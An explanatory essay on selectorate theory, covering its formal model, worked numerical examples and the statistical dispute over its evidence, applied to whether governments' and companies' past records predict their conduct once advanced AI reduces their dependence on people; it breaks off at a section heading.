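# Selectorate theory and whether a ruler's or company's past conduct predicts its conduct with advanced AI

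## The theory's basic ideas and the argument about AI

Selectorate theory is a theory in political science that explains how leaders behave by the number and kind of people whose support they need to stay in power. Its authors developed it to account for kings, presidents and dictators. It also bears on a newer question: who should direct the most capable AI systems, and how could anyone judge the candidates in advance? (Whoever does the directing, whether a person, a group or an institution, is the *controller*.)

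People tend to judge the governments and companies that might control advanced AI partly by their past conduct. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, ranked the actors he worries about most in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*. He put the Chinese Communist Party first, followed by democracies that are competitive in AI, undemocratic countries with large datacenters, and AI companies. He considered each actor's access to AI and starting political power, as well as any "existing history of repression". Using past conduct this way seems like common sense, because a government that already runs a surveillance state looks more dangerous than one that has respected elections for generations.

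Selectorate theory gives a reason to doubt that a ruler's or company's past conduct predicts its conduct with advanced AI. If leaders behave well mostly because they need many people, their good record may be poor evidence of how they would behave once they no longer needed those people.

### Origins and assumptions

Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, Alastair Smith, Randolph Siverson and James Morrow set the theory out at length in *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003). They began by asking why leaders who bring peace and prosperity often lose office, while others who preside over corruption and war stay in power. In an earlier, shorter account, *Political Competition and Economic Growth* (*Journal of Democracy*, 2001), they answered that under many political systems "good policy is bad politics". Bueno de Mesquita and Smith wrote a popular version, *The Dictator's Handbook* (2011), which covers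 companies as well as governments.

The theory assumes that leaders want to keep power, that every leader needs other people's support to rule, and that these supporters expect a reward and will desert to a rival who offers them more.

The assumption about leaders' motives is less cynical than it sounds. At a Harvard seminar that the university's Growth Lab transcribed in *#DevTalks* (2022), Bueno de Mesquita and Smith explained that leaders may care a good deal about policy, but that even a leader who wants office only to do good has to hold office to do it. Salon's 2017 interview with them had a more cynical headline, "All political leaders would rather be dictators". Bueno de Mesquita also recalled at the seminar a master's student who thought the theory was crazy and set out to show that leaders often step down willingly. The student went through hundreds of democratic leaders and found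 four who had left without some obvious pressure. One of those four moved to a top post in the European Union, and another became chief executive of one of the world's biggest corporations. This is a seminar anecdote, so it shouldn't carry much weight.

Selectorate theory assumes that no leader rules alone, and it treats this as a fixed fact about politics. The argument about AI depends on whether this will remain true.

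### Who matters to a leader, and what they get

The *selectorate* (S) is everyone who has some say in choosing the leader and could become one of the leader's essential supporters. In a democracy, this means all citizens who can vote. It can be just as large in an autocracy with rigged elections, such as Iraq under Saddam Hussein, which had universal adult suffrage. Monarchies have much smaller selectorates. When Richard I of England died in 1199, the choice among three candidates for the throne fell to 197 barons and the pope. In a company, the selectorate is the shareholders, who vote.

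The *winning coalition* (W) is the part of the selectorate whose support the leader needs to stay in power. *Political Institutions, Policy Choice and the Survival of Leaders*, another paper by the same four authors, calls it the "minimal set" of such people, so surplus supporters don't count. Bill Clinton's coalition in 1992 was either the roughly 43 percent of voters who chose him or, on a stricter count, just enough of them to beat George Bush's 38 percent. Either way, it included tens of millions of people. Saddam's consisted of the Republican Guard and his kinsmen from Tikrit. A medieval king needed the support of some of his barons, and a chief executive needs that of the directors and large shareholders who could otherwise force a dismissal.

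Formal rules can be a poor guide to W, the size of the winning coalition. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues give the example of India, where in many constituencies a local patron can deliver a whole bloc of votes. A prime minister there seems to need a huge number of voters but may need only a much smaller number of patrons. They find the same pattern in Mayor Daley's Chicago and in Mexico under its long-ruling party, the PRI. This is one reason they prefer to speak of coalition size, which varies by degrees, rather than divide governments into democracies and autocracies.

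Leaders can reward supporters in two ways. *Private goods* are rewards that only members of the winning coalition receive, such as money, offices and licence to be corrupt. *Public goods* are benefits that everyone in the society receives, such as security, public health and the rule of law. Most governments supply some of each:

- In a democracy like Clinton's United States, private goods are few and small for each supporter (a tax change or a welfare programme that favours the leader's voters, say), while honest courts serve people who voted for the other side too.
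- In a rigged-election autocracy, the inner circle may get black-market privileges and protection from the law. The army that guards the border still protects everybody.
- A king can grant an estate to one loyal baron, or he can keep the roads safe for all travellers.
- A chief executive can steer a consulting contract to a friendly director. A higher share price, by contrast, benefits every shareholder, and shareholders are the nearest thing a company has to a public in this sense.

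The size of the coalition determines which kind of reward buys more support for the same money. A dictator with a few hundred essential supporters can make each of them rich. A president who divided the same money among forty million voters would give each one very little, and would do better to spend it on something they can all use. This result comes from a formal model in which a leader and a challenger bid for the same supporters. Supporters who could easily lose their place under a new ruler tend to stay with the old one. This tendency, called the *loyalty norm*, is stronger when the coalition (W) is small relative to the selectorate (S). The revenue left after the leader has paid the coalition enough to keep it loyal is the *discretionary surplus*, which the leader can steal or spend on the public.

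### The argument in four steps

With these terms in hand, the argument about AI is short:

1. A leader's conduct depends mainly on whom the leader needs in order to hold power and get things done.
2. Democracies and companies built up their good records while they depended on many people.
3. Advanced AI could remove much of that dependence.
4. Those records are therefore weak evidence about how the same governments and companies would behave afterwards.

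Different people hold different parts of this argument. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, who developed the theory, hold premise 1, at least as far as it concerns the people who keep a leader in office. They wrote in 2001 that civic-mindedness is "neither necessary nor sufficient" for successful public policy, and that what counts is a system that makes leaders rely on a large coalition drawn from a large selectorate. They often cite Leopold II, who was a reforming king in Belgium during the same years that his rule in the Congo was murderous. Similarly, they expect a large coalition to produce many institutional features, such as an independent judiciary, a free press and civil liberties, that are not part of its definition. If they are right, those features would be less of an independent safeguard than they seem.

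Premise 1 is contested. Political scientists dispute whether the cross-country data support the theory, and *Power Tool or Dull Blade?* questions whether "selectorate" and "winning coalition" are useful terms in autocracies that have no working formal rules for changing leaders. The premise includes the word "mainly" because, under the theory, character can still matter, but a leader who needs many people has little room to act on it.

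Premise 2 is a claim about history, and the facts behind it come mostly from people who worry about AI. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, write that citizens contribute to the state through tax revenue, the security apparatus and the legal system. Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, writes that capital and labour have depended on each other throughout history. He thinks that if AI ended this dependency, elites would have an incentive to undo the progressive reforms of the twentieth century, including public education. He presents this as a tail risk, not a forecast.

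*Dependence* here means any need for other people's support, labour, taxes or obedience, not only the need for a winning coalition. A worker with no vote is outside the selectorate, but a ruler who lives off her taxes still needs her to be healthy and skilled enough to earn. Bueno de Mesquita accepted this at the Growth Lab seminar, where he said that small-coalition governments supply some public goods because somebody has to produce the revenue that pays the coalition. The wider sense matters a great deal for companies. The people who can dismiss a chief executive may be few, so if a company has depended on many people, they were mostly customers, employees and officials who had no say in choosing its leader.

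Premise 3 has the most defenders. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, cite the 2003 book on selectorate theory for the point that even dictators rely on a coalition to administer the state and prevent uprisings, and that this coalition can abandon them. They argue that dictators would no longer depend on a coalition if AI systems that obeyed them could perform the state's key functions, including those of the army and the police. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, extend the worry to established democracies, where they think a very small group or even one person could seize power by replacing human personnel with loyal AI. Amodei's essay ranks actors partly by their history, but it also gives a similar reason to trust good records less. He writes that today's autocrats need people to carry out their orders, and that people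 often refuse to go past a certain point. He adds that democracies have safeguards against turning their armies and intelligence services on their own people, but that AI tools need so few operators that a government might get around those safeguards.

A second group of writers supports premise 3 by pointing to rentier states, which live on oil or similar income and need little from their citizens. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) cites the finding that states tend to be less accountable when they depend little on their citizens' taxes, and extends it to institutions that no longer need human work. The position paper *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) makes the same comparison for governments that would tax AI capital instead of wages. It also claims that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. That is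 plainly untrue of Saudi Arabia, where the state spends heavily on its citizens and gives them very little say. The Gulf monarchies are therefore better evidence that rentier states are unaccountable than that their citizens are poor.

Selectorate theory's founders have not made this argument about AI in the works discussed here, and some of their views count against it. At the Growth Lab seminar, held four weeks before the release of ChatGPT, the moderator asked them about technology. They replied that it "bites both ways", since it helps protesters coordinate and helps governments watch them, and that the internet had not changed anyone's basic incentives. When an audience member asked about windfalls, they said that a small-coalition government that finds oil will provide less for its people, but a large-coalition government can't do this because the voters would throw it out.

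This last answer shows that the argument from money is incomplete, because income that requires no workers does not by itself free a government from its voters. AI would also have to replace people who could remove the leader, or the soldiers and officials who would otherwise refuse to help the leader ignore an election. The argument from loyal armies and bureaucracies supports premise 3 better because it is about those people. In *Liberalism Forever*, Goldstein and Salib (2026) doubt the pessimists' case more generally, arguing that writers on these dangers underestimate the institutional dynamics that helped liberal societies avoid previously predicted crises.

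If all three premises are true, they support a claim about what past conduct can show, not a prediction that whoever controls advanced AI will behave badly. Suppose one president cares about the public and another cares only about keeping the job. If both need forty million voters, both may build hospitals and respect the courts, and someone who knew only their records could not tell them apart. If they no longer needed voters, one might continue to do these things while the other stopped, but their records would not show which president would do which.

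In selectorate theory, a milder version of this occurs among rulers who already have small coalitions. These rulers have a large discretionary surplus and use it in very different ways. At the Growth Lab seminar, Bueno de Mesquita classed Mobutu of Zaire and Marcos of the Philippines as thieves, Lee Kuan Yew of Singapore and Deng Xiaoping of China as civic-minded rulers with good ideas, and Kwame Nkrumah of Ghana as a civic-minded ruler with bad ones.

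The argument does not exonerate governments with bad records. Like an elected leader's restraint, an autocrat's repression may partly result from the ruler's situation, so it is also imperfect evidence of character. But an autocrat already depends on few people, so AI would change an autocrat's situation less than an elected leader's. A record of repression may therefore be a better guide to conduct with advanced AI than a record of restraint under elections.

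## How the model derives conduct from coalition size

In selectorate theory's formal model, a leader and a challenger bid for the same supporters with money from the same treasury, and the supporters choose the better offer. The leader's character doesn't affect how much they must spend to stay in office. That amount, and whether it goes to public or private goods, depends mainly on the sizes of the winning coalition (W) and the selectorate (S).

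### How the bidding works

In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' 2002 version, each round starts with a fixed revenue. The incumbent picks a coalition, spends some of the revenue on public goods and some on private goods divided equally among the coalition's members, and keeps the rest. A challenger then proposes a coalition and a budget, and the selectorate chooses between the two candidates. The incumbent loses office only if fewer than W of her supporters stay with her and at least W members of the challenger's coalition choose him. She has no reason to pay more supporters than she needs, so a single defection can be enough to remove her.

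The challenger gets nothing if he loses, so his best bid is to promise the entire treasury, divided between public and private goods in the way his coalition likes best. If supporters could rely on that promise, the incumbent would have to spend everything too.

The incumbent saves money because the challenger can't commit to keep paying the same people. On the way to power he takes help from anyone who offers it, but once in office he prefers people he likes and trusts. *Political Life Cycles* (Melnick, Smith and Bueno de Mesquita, 2026) gives two examples. Kim Jong-un ousted his uncle, who had helped bring him to power, about a year after consolidating his rule. Six of the 21 ministers in Fidel Castro's first cabinet had gone by the end of 1960.

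The model puts a number on this danger. It treats every member of the selectorate as equally likely to be among the W people whom the new ruler turns out to prefer. A defector's chance of a lasting place is then W/S, and the risk of exclusion is 1 − W/S. If a ruler needs 10 supporters from a selectorate of 20, a defector has an even chance of ending up outside. If the selectorate has 1,000 members, the risk is 99 percent. (Castro could have picked ministers from millions of Cubans and still kept most of his, so W/S is an idealisation rather than a forecast of turnover.)

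The loyalty norm comes from this calculation. The incumbent's supporters already have places in her coalition, so she can keep their support while offering less than the challenger promises. The least she can offer leaves the supporter most tempted to defect indifferent between staying and leaving. The remaining revenue is her discretionary surplus.

### Why large coalitions get public goods

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues explain the choice between public and private goods with an example. A leader has $1,000, which would buy a public good worth $20 to each person in the society. If she needs 10 supporters, she can instead give each of them $100, which they would much prefer. If she needs 100, she can give each only $10, and they would rather have the public good. The switch comes at 50 supporters, and the leader's motives are the same above and below that number.

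Smith gave a less hypothetical example in a talk transcribed as Carnegie Council's *The Dictator's Handbook* (2011). A country that wanted to host the football World Cup needed 12 votes on the executive committee of FIFA, the sport's governing body, and bribes were reportedly about $800,000 a vote. The International Olympic Committee required about 55 votes, reportedly at about $200,000 each. These figures rest on press allegations, but if they are roughly right, the total bribes were similar ($9.6 million and $11 million) and each voter's share was much smaller in the larger body. Smith suggested letting several thousand past medallists vote on where to hold the games. Bidders could not afford to bribe that many voters, so they would have to compete on the quality of their facilities.

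Leaders with large coalitions still hand out private goods, but the same spending gives each supporter less. In *The Dictator's Handbook* (2011), Bueno de Mesquita and Smith imagine Iran and Turkey each spending $5 billion on private rewards, a figure they chose because they couldn't know the real ones. Divided among an Iranian coalition of 100,000 people, which they thought was an overestimate, this comes to $50,000 each, more than ten times the average income. In Turkey, 20 million voters would get $250 each, an amount for which they say few people would beat their fellow citizens.

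### A worked example

This illustration uses simpler formulas than the published model. Revenue is 100. A supporter's benefit is z + √g, where z is the amount of private goods each supporter receives and g is the amount of public goods. The square root means that each extra unit of public goods adds less benefit than the one before. Total spending is g + Wz, because the leader pays for public goods once and for private goods for each of the W supporters.

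Suppose a bidder wants to make every supporter slightly better off. Each unit of extra benefit costs W with private goods and 2√g with public goods, which starts near zero and rises with g. The bidder therefore buys public goods until 2√g equals W, which gives g = W²/4, and spends the rest on private goods. When W is 20 or more, the bidder spends the whole revenue of 100 on public goods.

When W = 10 and S = 20, the challenger promises 25 in public goods and divides the other 75 among ten people, who get 7.5 each. A defector is sure to get the public goods, which are worth √25 = 5, but has only a 10/20 chance of getting the private goods. The challenger's offer is therefore worth 5 + 3.75 = 8.75. The incumbent can match this by supplying the same 25 in public goods and giving each of her ten supporters 3.75. She spends 62.5 and keeps 37.5.

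The same steps give the other rows of this table:

| W | S | Public goods | Private goods per supporter | Total spent | Leader keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20 | 25 | 3.75 | 62.5 | 37.5 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 25 | 0.075 | 25.75 | 74.25 |
| 2 | 1,000 | 1 | 0.099 | about 1.2 | about 98.8 |
| 20 | 1,000 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 |

In general, the leader keeps (1 − W/S) × (100 − W²/4). The second bracket is the money the challenger would spend on private goods, and the first is the share of it the leader saves because defectors might not receive any of it. She saves nothing on public goods, since defectors would enjoy the challenger's public goods even if he left them out of his coalition. A large coalition therefore weakens loyalty in two ways, by improving a defector's odds of a place in the challenger's coalition and by making that place worth less.

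Enlarging the selectorate from 20 to 1,000 lowers the cost of keeping supporters, and the leader keeps the savings, so public spending doesn't change. Shrinking the coalition from 10 to 2 cuts public spending from 25 to 1.

In the example, a leader's character has little effect on the budget when the coalition is large. With W = 20, a thief and a philanthropist would choose identical budgets, because either would lose office by spending the money any other way. With W = 2, either could spend nearly 99 units as they liked.

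### How the published model differs

The illustration treats the contest as a single event and applies the risk of exclusion to everything the challenger promises. In the published model, the contest repeats indefinitely. A defector is certain to receive the first round of rewards, because the challenger needs that person's help to take power. The defector's chance of a place in the coalition falls to W/S only in later periods.

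Bueno de Mesquita and Smith (2008), in *Political Survival and Endogenous Institutional Change*, give the condition for the incumbent's survival in a form that is fairly easy to read. Rearranged slightly, it is:

(√ĝ + √ẑ) − (√g + √z) ≤ [δ/(1 − δ)] × (1 − W/S) × √z

Letters with hats refer to the challenger's offer, and those without refer to the incumbent's. The left side is how much less the incumbent offers today than the challenger. The right side is the value of the future private goods that a defector would expect to lose. The discount factor δ is the weight people put on a reward next period compared with the same reward now. The incumbent can underbid the challenger today by up to the value of the defector's expected loss.

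Applying this condition to the illustration (with z in place of √z, a selectorate of 1,000 and δ = 0.9) gives the following:

| W | Leader keeps | Each supporter's benefit | Everyone else's benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 89.8 | 10.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 89.1 | 6.0 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 84.3 | 4.4 | 2.5 |
| 10 | 67.4 | 5.8 | 5.0 |
| 20 | 0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |

As the coalition grows, the leader still keeps less and outsiders still get more. But members of a tiny coalition now do very well, which is closer to how real inner circles live. In the single contest, each of two supporters would have a benefit of only about 1.1.

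When people care more about the future, they fear exclusion more, so the incumbent can pay them less now. This result surprised Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, who conclude that under their theory "patience is not a virtue", whereas much of the literature on cooperation treats patience as helpful.

In the published model, the risk of exclusion comes from leaders' *affinities*, their personal preferences for some supporters over others, which might come from shared ethnicity, ideology or old friendship. Everyone knows the incumbent's affinities, but nobody knows the challenger's until he takes office, when they become clear at once and he reshuffles his coalition. Even tiny affinities give a new ruler a reason to drop some of the people who helped him.

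Melnick and colleagues replace this sudden revelation with slow learning. A leader always assures supporters that she likes them, and they always try to seem likeable, so she discovers only gradually whom she wants to remove. Supporters who have survived several reshuffles grow confident of their places, so she can spend less to keep them. A long-serving leader therefore spends less in total, supplies fewer public goods and provides a larger share of the rewards as private goods, even if W and S stay the same. The effect is small compared with that of coalition size. Still, a leader's early record may be better than her later conduct, even if neither her character nor the institutions change.

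Their version also makes the required payment harder to separate from the surplus. In the 2002 model, an incumbent who pays enough is certain to survive, but here a run of bad luck can bring down any leader, and extra spending reduces the danger. A leader keeps spending until a little more safety is no longer worth the money, so her surplus partly reflects how much risk she will accept.

These results all assume that W is no more than about half of S. If the rules require a supermajority, the incumbent can survive without a winning coalition by keeping enough supporters to stop the challenger from forming one. If the challenger needs 80 of 100 selectors, the incumbent needs only 21. Raising W further then reduces the number of people she has to satisfy, so she shifts back towards private goods, as she would if W were small.

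### Which institutions each group would choose

Leaders want a small W and a large S because, as the tables show, they then have few people to pay and many who could replace them. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues conclude that leaders most prefer autocracy with universal suffrage and rigged elections. At the Carnegie Council, Smith argued that these elections, which people often think dictators hold to look legitimate, also remind the people around the leader that almost anyone could take their jobs. A junta that must recruit from among generals, or a theocracy that needs trained clerics, has fewer replacements to threaten its members with.

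People outside the coalition receive only public goods, so they gain from a larger W. In the published model, they also prefer a smaller S, because it weakens the coalition's loyalty to the leader and forces the leader to spend more.

Whether supporters gain from a larger coalition depends on its current size. In the second table, their benefit falls from 10.5 to 4.4 as the coalition grows from one to five, because they share private goods with more people. It then climbs back to 10 as weaker loyalty forces the leader to spend more and the money moves into public goods. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith (2022), in *Institutional Change as a Response to Unrealized Threats*, argue that this makes middle-sized coalitions unstable, since their members could gain from either a purge or a move towards democracy. Members of a large coalition would lose if it shrank, which gives them a selfish reason to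 defend democratic institutions.

A purge helps only the supporters who survive it, and they rarely know for certain beforehand that they will, so a leader has to carry it out suddenly. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith describe how Saddam Hussein did this in July 1979, six days after becoming president of Iraq. He called the country's leading officials to a meeting and announced that he had discovered a plot, which was probably fictional. He then read out the names of 68 supposed plotters, one at a time. Guards led them away, and the regime later executed 22 of them. Once the remaining officials realised they were safe, they cheered.

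In the 2022 paper, Bueno de Mesquita and Smith argue that a leader who fears a coup will shrink the coalition to remove disloyal members, while one who fears a mass uprising will enlarge it to appease the public. Even a selfish ruler may therefore liberalise if the threat of an uprising is serious enough.

### When the coalition shrinks to nothing

In the single-contest illustration, the public spending (W²/4) and private goods spending required of the leader both approach zero as W does, so the amount she keeps approaches the full 100. With one supporter drawn from a selectorate of 1,000, she keeps about 99.7.

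The repeated model behaves differently when the coalition is very small. With one essential supporter, the leader in the second table still pays out about 10, because a challenger could offer that person nearly the whole treasury for a single betrayal, and the incumbent has to provide enough over time to make betrayal unattractive. As W approaches zero, the payment approaches a floor of (1 − δ) times revenue, or 10 in this case. The floor depends on how much people value additional private goods (it is about 1 with the square-root formula that Bueno de Mesquita and Smith use), but it stays above zero. The payment disappears only when W is exactly zero, because then no one's defection can remove the leader.

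The model stops applying when a ruler goes from needing one indispensable supporter to needing none. It still covers a dictator who has replaced nearly all of his guards and officials with machines but needs one engineer to keep them running.

A ruler with no coalition (W = 0) who still lived off taxes would have a reason to supply public goods. In the 2008 version of the model, healthy and informed citizens produce more, so some public spending raises tax revenue. The ruler would pay for public goods up to the point where another unit cost more than it brought in. The reason to supply them would disappear if the ruler's revenue no longer depended on the citizens' work.

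With both reasons gone, the entire budget is discretionary, and the model no longer determines how the leader spends it. In selectorate theory, discretionary money is any money that the leader does not need for political survival. She could spend it on a palace or a children's hospital, even though the formal payoff counts unspent revenue as a gain to her. The model therefore implies that a ruler with no coalition would have no political reason to serve the public, but not that she would refuse to.

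The theory's founders did not extend it to W = 0, since they assume that no leader rules alone. *The Dictator's Handbook* treats rulers such as Genghis Khan as coming as close to absolute power as anyone can. Historical dictators all had supporters to reward, so evidence about them can cover small values of W but not W = 0 itself.

### What leaders have done with the surplus

The theory doesn't determine how leaders use their surplus. *The Dictator's Handbook* grants that they can spend any money at their discretion on doing good, but argues that successful leaders must rank good deeds "a distant third", behind their own survival and their control over revenue.

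Some leaders take the money for themselves. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith have a "Haul of Fame" for such rulers. At the Carnegie Council talk, Bueno de Mesquita cited Kim Jong-il, who had accumulated $4 billion in a country where annual income per person was below $1,000.

At the Growth Lab seminar they compared Deng Xiaoping, one of their civic-minded autocrats, with the Chinese leadership before him. Both chose policies that kept them in power, but Deng's let the economy grow, while his predecessors' impoverished the country and killed millions of people. Bueno de Mesquita warned that people tend to pick out the successful autocrats afterwards and forget the others. On this view, Lee Kuan Yew's Singapore, which many admire, is one good outcome among the very different outcomes that autocracies produce.

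These cases suggest that character matters more when the surplus is large, but they don't isolate its effect. Deng also differed from a well-meaning failure such as Nkrumah in ideas, advice and luck. And a ruler who still has a coalition isn't entirely free to spend the surplus as he likes. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues suggest that a leader can use unspent money to pay supporters in a crisis, so a ruler who gives it all away is less safe. Some public goods also help people organise against the government. In the 2008 model, a free press and freedom of assembly increase the chance that a rebellion will succeed.

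Bueno de Mesquita explained Muammar Gaddafi's fall this way at the Carnegie Council. Gaddafi had loosened controls on the Libyan press, educated his people for about two years longer than neighbouring countries did, and reduced torture, all of which made rebellion easier or less frightening. Smith gave the older example of Julius Caesar, who tried to ease the people's burdens at the expense of his friends, and his friends killed him. Both are tidy explanations of complicated events, made after the fact. But if they are even partly right, some autocrats have been less generous than they would have liked, so a ruler's stinginess with the surplus doesn't purely reflect character either.

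## What cross-country data show about coalition size

If leaders behave well mainly because they need many people's backing, countries whose leaders need larger coalitions should have better public services and less corruption. In their 2003 book, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues tested this on data from most of the world's countries and reported strong support. Two other political scientists later found a statistical error in the tests, and much of the support disappeared when they corrected it. Researchers still disagree about how much of the pattern comes from coalition size and how much from democracy in general.

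### How the book measured W and S

Nobody records how many supporters each leader needs, so Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues inferred it from existing databases of political institutions. Bormann, Eichenauer and Hug (2016), in *Ethnic winning coalitions and the political economy of aid*, set out the coding. A country gets one point for each of these conditions:

- The government is not a military regime.
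- The chief executive did not inherit the office or win it in a rigged, unopposed election.
- Recruitment to the office is open.
- The country has a competitive party system.

W is the total divided by four, so it can take only five values from 0 to 1. S has three values, depending on whether the country has no legislature, an appointed one or an elected one.

These scores don't measure the number of people in each group. Any country that meets all four conditions has a W of 1, whether its leader needs 30 percent of the voters or 50 percent, and a W of 0 doesn't mean that a dictator has no supporters. Bormann and colleagues also found that W was larger than S in 1,513 of 12,459 observations, although a coalition can't be larger than the selectorate it is part of. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues called their measures "crude and primitive", but thought them good enough to show whether politics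 broadly followed the theory.

They estimated that people live nearly 13.5 years longer under the largest coalitions than under the smallest, and that moving from the smallest to the largest cuts illiteracy by 20 to 40 percent. Governments with large coalitions also spent more and had less corruption. To illustrate the effect on growth, they imagined two societies that both started with an income of $2,000 per person. After a century, income per person would be $23,627 in the society with the large coalition and still $2,000 in the one with the small coalition.

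Democracies have healthier citizens, which would have surprised few political scientists. The book's bold claim was that coalition size explains this better than democracy's other features do.

### The statistical error

*Democracy and the Logic of Political Survival* (Clarke and Stone 2008) reran the tests in the two core empirical chapters of *The Logic of Political Survival*, using the book's publicly released data and code. It focused on how the book separated the effect of coalition size from that of democracy.

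Separating coalition size (W) from democracy is hard because countries with a high W usually score high on standard measures of democracy too. The correlation is about 0.8, out of a maximum of 1. The usual solution is a regression that includes both, which estimates how an outcome varies with W among equally democratic countries. Variation that W and democracy share doesn't count towards the estimate for either.

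Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues instead used *residualization*. They predicted each country's democracy score from W and S, then put the residual, the part of the score that the prediction missed, into the main regression in place of the score itself. They treated income the same way. But the residual is, by construction, unrelated to W, so including it can't change the estimate for W, and everything that W and democracy have in common still counts as an effect of W.

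This method could wrongly suggest that big feet make children better readers. Older children have bigger feet and read better, so a researcher should control for age. If the researcher controls only for the part of age that shoe size doesn't predict, shoe size will still seem to explain most of the improvement in reading.

Clarke and Stone used government spending to show that residualization amounts to leaving democracy out of the regression. When W was the only factor, moving from the smallest to the largest coalition was associated with extra spending of 7.76 percent of GDP. When they added the democracy residuals, the estimate was still 7.76.

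They then reran the book's regressions with democracy and income as ordinary controls. This table gives some of the estimated differences between the smallest and largest coalitions, mostly from a longer draft that Clarke and Stone (2006) had circulated under the same title:

| Outcome | Book's method | Ordinary controls |
|---|---|---|
| Government spending (percent of GDP) | +2.32 | −4.47 |
| Life expectancy (years) | +13.45 | +2.74 |
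| Illiteracy (percentage points) | −36.41 | −12.55 |
| Political rights (seven-point scale) | +5.85 | +1.23 |
| Freedom from corruption (index) | +4.87 | +0.68, not significant |

The result for spending reversed, so that larger coalitions went with lower spending. Of the 70 coefficients Clarke and Stone re-estimated, 28 were no longer statistically significant, meaning that chance could easily account for them, and another five were significant in the opposite direction. In total, 33 of the 70 no longer supported the theory. Residualization had exaggerated the effect of coalition size in 64 of the 70 regressions, or 91 percent. (Many of the 70 come in pairs, one for W and one for W/S. The two correlate at 0.99, so there were fewer independent tests than the total suggests, and none of them could separate the effect of coalition size from that of the loyalty norm.)

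In the 2006 draft, the book's results remained significant for three of four education measures and seven of ten public health measures. Most of the effects were much smaller, but an extra 2.7 years of life is still a substantial benefit. The theory did worst on what the book called core public goods, such as civil liberties and peace. The effect on civil liberties disappeared, and in one regression larger coalitions were associated with more war.

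The failure of coalition size to explain civil liberties is weaker evidence against selectorate theory than it looks. Political scientists often use the same ratings of civil liberties and political rights to measure democracy, so once a regression controls for democracy, little variation in those ratings remains for coalition size to explain.

The growth result has a similar problem. The book's estimate of 2.9 percent a year fell to about zero in a regression that controlled for civil liberties, political rights, investment and savings. In the theory, a large coalition improves at least the first two, so it could still raise growth through them. However, the critics took these controls from the book, so they can hardly be blamed for the choice.

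Clarke and Stone accepted that the theory might be right and the data poor. They also tested it with a measure that the political scientist Bingham Powell had built for another purpose, the share of the electorate that voted for the parties in government. The results supported the theory in two tests, contradicted it in ten and were not significant in 17. Powell's measure is closer to a real W/S, but it covers only 20 countries, all democracies, so it can't show whether leaders who need millions of voters behave differently from leaders who need a few generals.

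### What controlling for democracy can settle

Clarke and Stone were right about the statistics, but whether their corrected estimates are the true effects of coalition size depends on which variables cause which.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues told Clarke and Stone privately that they regarded democracy as a result of coalition size. If so, a regression has to leave democracy out to measure the whole effect of coalition size, including the part that works through a free press or independent courts. But such a regression counts everything that coalition size and democracy share as an effect of coalition size, so it can't support the book's boldest claim, that coalition size matters more than democracy.

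Income raises the same question, and it accounts for more of the change in the spending result than democracy does. Clarke and Stone give a formula for the bias, with figures from a similar regression on savings. By this formula, democracy accounts for about 2.9 points of the fall in the spending result from 2.32 to −4.47, and income for about 3.9. If large coalitions make countries rich, and rich countries spend more, controlling for income hides a real effect of coalition size. But wealth may also help explain why some countries have large coalitions. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith cite research by Adam Przeworski and Fernando Limongi, who found that democracy becomes permanent once a country is rich enough.

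It is also unclear what it means to enlarge the coalition while holding democracy constant. Full democracies all have a W of 1, so the corrected estimates depend heavily on differences among less democratic governments, such as whether the ruler is a general or a civilian. These differences may have little to do with how many supporters the ruler needs.

The argument about AI depends more on which part of democracy produces good conduct than on whether "coalition size" or "democracy" is the better label. If leaders provide hospitals because voters can remove them, they are responding to their dependence on voters, and premise 1 still stands even if W measures that dependence poorly. If public-spirited habits or professional courts improve conduct independently, good conduct might continue for some time after leaders stopped depending on voters. The corrected regressions can't distinguish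 between these possibilities because a general democracy score combines all these influences.

### The reply and the 2022 measure

Morrow, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, who wrote the book, replied in the same issue of the *American Political Science Review* with *Retesting Selectorate Theory* (2008). They accepted the criticism of residualization and ran new tests without it. They examined 31 public goods and private benefits and controlled for the elements of democracy that are not part of W. Coalition size had a significant effect in the predicted direction on 28 of the 31, and in 25 cases it explained more of the variation than those other elements.

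Clarke and Stone tested whether W adds anything to an overall democracy score that shares some of W's components. Morrow and colleagues compared those components with democracy's other features. Both sets of results could be correct, because open recruitment and party competition may predict public services better than the other features do, even if W adds little to a score that already includes them.

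Gallagher and Hanson (2013), in *Authoritarian Survival, Resilience, and the Selectorate Theory*, remained sceptical after the reply because the measures of W and S had not improved. They also cite an earlier study in which Hanson found only weak and inconsistent evidence that W affects public goods beyond what ordinary measures of political rights and competition already capture.

A better measure came 14 years later. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith (2022), in *A new indicator of coalition size*, used data from V-Dem, a project that asks experts to rate political institutions in nearly every country, with records going back to 1789. Their new W averages four ratings:

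- how independent the body that runs elections is
- how independent opposition parties are from the government
- how easily people can form parties
- how far succession is closed, because it passes through a family, the military or a single party

The result can take thousands of values instead of five. It can therefore distinguish one democracy from another, which the old measure couldn't do.

Bueno de Mesquita and Smith compared the new W with eight widely used indicators of regime type on 30 measures of government policy. The new W generally predicted policy better than the other indicators, both across all countries and among democracies and non-democracies separately. This is the best evidence so far that the theory identifies something that a general democracy score misses. But all four of its ratings describe elections, parties and succession rather than the number of supporters. The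 comparison therefore shows that open political competition is associated with better policy, which is consistent with selectorate theory but also with many other accounts of why democracy works.

*Winning Coalition Size, State Capacity, and Time Horizons* (2015) tested the theory on one public good, air pollution control, and found little support for it. But countries with large coalitions controlled pollution better than autocracies when they also had capable states and stable regimes. Even a leader whose voters want clean air may lack the inspectors to provide it.

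### Measuring supporters directly

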